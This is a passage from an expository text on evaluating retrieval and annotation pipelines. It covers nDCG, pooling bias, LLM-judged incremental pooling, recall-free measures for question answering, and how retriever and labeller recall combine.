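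Measures of ranking quality can have this problem too. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the relevance of the returned passages, dividing the value at rank i by log₂(i + 1) so that lower ranks count for less. If the relevant passages among five results are at ranks 1 and 3, DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Normalized DCG (nDCG) divides this by the DCG of an ideal ranking. If the corpus has only two relevant passages, the ideal is 1.63 and nDCG is 0.92. If it has five or more, the ideal is 2.95 and nDCG is 0.51. Reviewers who saw only the five results could calculate DCG but not nDCG, because they wouldn't know how many relevant passages the corpus has.

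The Text Retrieval Conference collections described earlier use what *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) calls depth-k pooling, in which assessors judge each system's top k documents. Scoring conventionally treats every unjudged document as non-relevant. This overstates recall for the participating systems, because the total omits relevant documents that none of them returned. A later system that finds some of those documents gets no credit for them, and its measured precision falls.

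Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) measured the second effect in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. They removed one family of search systems at a time from the pool and counted as non-relevant the documents that only that family had found. On a collection of COVID-19 research, this lowered nDCG at 10 by up to 0.055 and reversed the order of ten pairs of systems. On a set of general questions, it lowered nDCG at 10 by at most 0.008 and reversed no pairs.

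Their remedy is to have a language model judge every new document that a new system returns, while reusing all the old judgments. With 11 systems, this took about 650,000 judgments instead of 1.9 million. Precision and DCG for the existing systems stay the same as the pool grows, because they depend only on a system's own results. Recall and nDCG change, but on any one query they change by the same factor for every system, so the ranking of the systems stays the same. The ranking could still change when scores are averaged over many queries. When the systems were added in 500 random orders, this happened only to pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.001.

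Pooling is therefore much better at ranking search systems than at measuring their recall. A relevant document that none of the 11 systems ranks in its top 100 is never judged, although the paper says that judging everything the systems return leaves no relevant document unassessed. The pooled recall figures were 17% to 39% lower than those from the datasets' human labels, because the judging model counted more documents as relevant. Measured recall thus depends substantially on the judge, even when the ranking of systems changes little.

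### The case for doing without recall

If search results are used only to answer a question, finding every relevant document may not matter. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) tests whether measures that ignore the total number of relevant documents predict answer quality as well as measures that use that total.

The test drew on four public sources. Each query came with 10 to 100 candidate documents, of which 2 to 15 were relevant, so the true recall was known. Four small retrieval models ranked the candidates. GPT-4o-mini then wrote one answer from the top K documents and an "ideal" answer from all the relevant ones, and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the ideal answer's information the first answer contained. On 96 answers, its scores agreed well with those of the three researchers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 to 0.82).

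Schwartz and colleagues compared four measures by how closely they tracked this score. Let h be the number of relevant documents in the top K and C the number in the whole collection. The benchmark was a weighted form of F1,

F = h / (αK + (1 − α)C),

where α sets the weight of precision against recall. A variant replaced C with the number of relevant documents in the top 2K, which requires judging only twice as many results. They also tested nDCG and a new measure that they call T (unrelated to the T used earlier for the number of correct labels):

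T = (1 − α)h − α(K − h)/K.

T rewards each relevant document and subtracts a penalty for the share of irrelevant ones, so it doesn't need C.

T did about as well as F overall. It tracked answer quality better on scientific abstracts and single sentences from Wikipedia, worse on web search passages, and about equally on the rest. nDCG was usually worse than F, except on the abstracts when K was several times larger than C. In that case, the crude estimate from the top 2K did even better than the true C. The researchers suspect that highly ranked relevant documents are also the most useful for writing an answer.

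These results support monitoring a question-answering system without recall when nobody can label the whole collection. They don't show that missing documents are harmless, since the ideal answer used all the relevant documents and incomplete answers lost points. The correlations were also moderate at best, from 0.22 to 0.60 for the best measure in each group of queries. For each measure with an α, the researchers picked the value that gave the highest correlation on the same data, which inflates the correlations for both F and T. They also warn that the findings may not hold for larger numbers of relevant documents.

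T adds no information about recall. For a fixed K, it simplifies to h(1 − α + α/K) − α, which increases linearly with h. On any one query, T therefore ranks search systems exactly as precision does, and as recall would, because C is the same for all of them. But if h is 6, T is the same whether the collection holds 6 relevant documents or 60. Missing the other 54 may not matter to someone who wants a good answer, but a study of how often a topic occurs would undercount it by a factor of ten.

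Schwartz and colleagues also list nDCG among the measures that don't need C. That is true only if the ideal ranking is a reordering of the documents the system returned. In that case, nDCG measures how well the system ordered those documents, not how many relevant documents it missed.

### Pipelines that retrieve before labelling

Many annotation projects combine search and labelling, because sending every passage to a language model costs too much. A retriever selects passages that look relevant, and the model labels only those. Overall recall is then

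retriever's recall × labeller's recall on the retrieved passages.

Suppose a code applies to 900 passages, the retriever selects 720 of them, and the labeller finds 648 of the 720. The retriever's recall is 80%, the labeller's is 90%, and overall recall is 72%. Improving the labeller can't raise overall recall above 80%. The *ABCD-LINK* pipeline had this kind of limit.

The labeller's recall must be measured on the retrieved passages, which may be easier than the others because they contain obvious keywords. Using its recall on a general sample could make the product too high or too low. Researchers looking for misses must also sample the passages that the retriever discarded. If they read only the retrieved passages without a label, they can find the 72 that the labeller missed but none of the 180 that it never received, and they will report a recall of 90%.

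*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) gives the same advice about a pipeline that matches predicted research ideas to later papers. To measure the whole pipeline's recall, the paper recommends that a future check look for matches beyond the retrieval stage. A blind check by eight annotators put the pipeline's recall at only 4.3%, though the annotators agreed poorly with one another.

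A retriever can also select codes instead of passages. For the twelve types of political violence described earlier, Tai and Li included only some of the codebook entries in each prompt. Their retriever selected the six entries most similar to the report and up to three others that coders might confuse with them. The selected entries included the correct one for 96.9% of reports overall and for at least 90% of reports of each type.

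This lets us tell which stage caused the misses. The model's recall for government attacks on civilians was 46%. If the retriever supplied the entry for that label in at least 90% of those reports, the model chose it in at most 51% of the reports where it was available, and the retriever accounts for at most 10 of the 54 percentage points of missed labels. A larger codebook would be a harder test, because a retriever that returns nine of twelve entries can omit only three.

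Tai and Li could calculate the 96.9% only because every report had a reference label. No one could tell from the model's output alone that the right entry was missing from the prompt, because the model would choose another. A project without reference labels could have people code a random sample of texts using the full codebook, then check how often the retriever had supplied the codes they chose.
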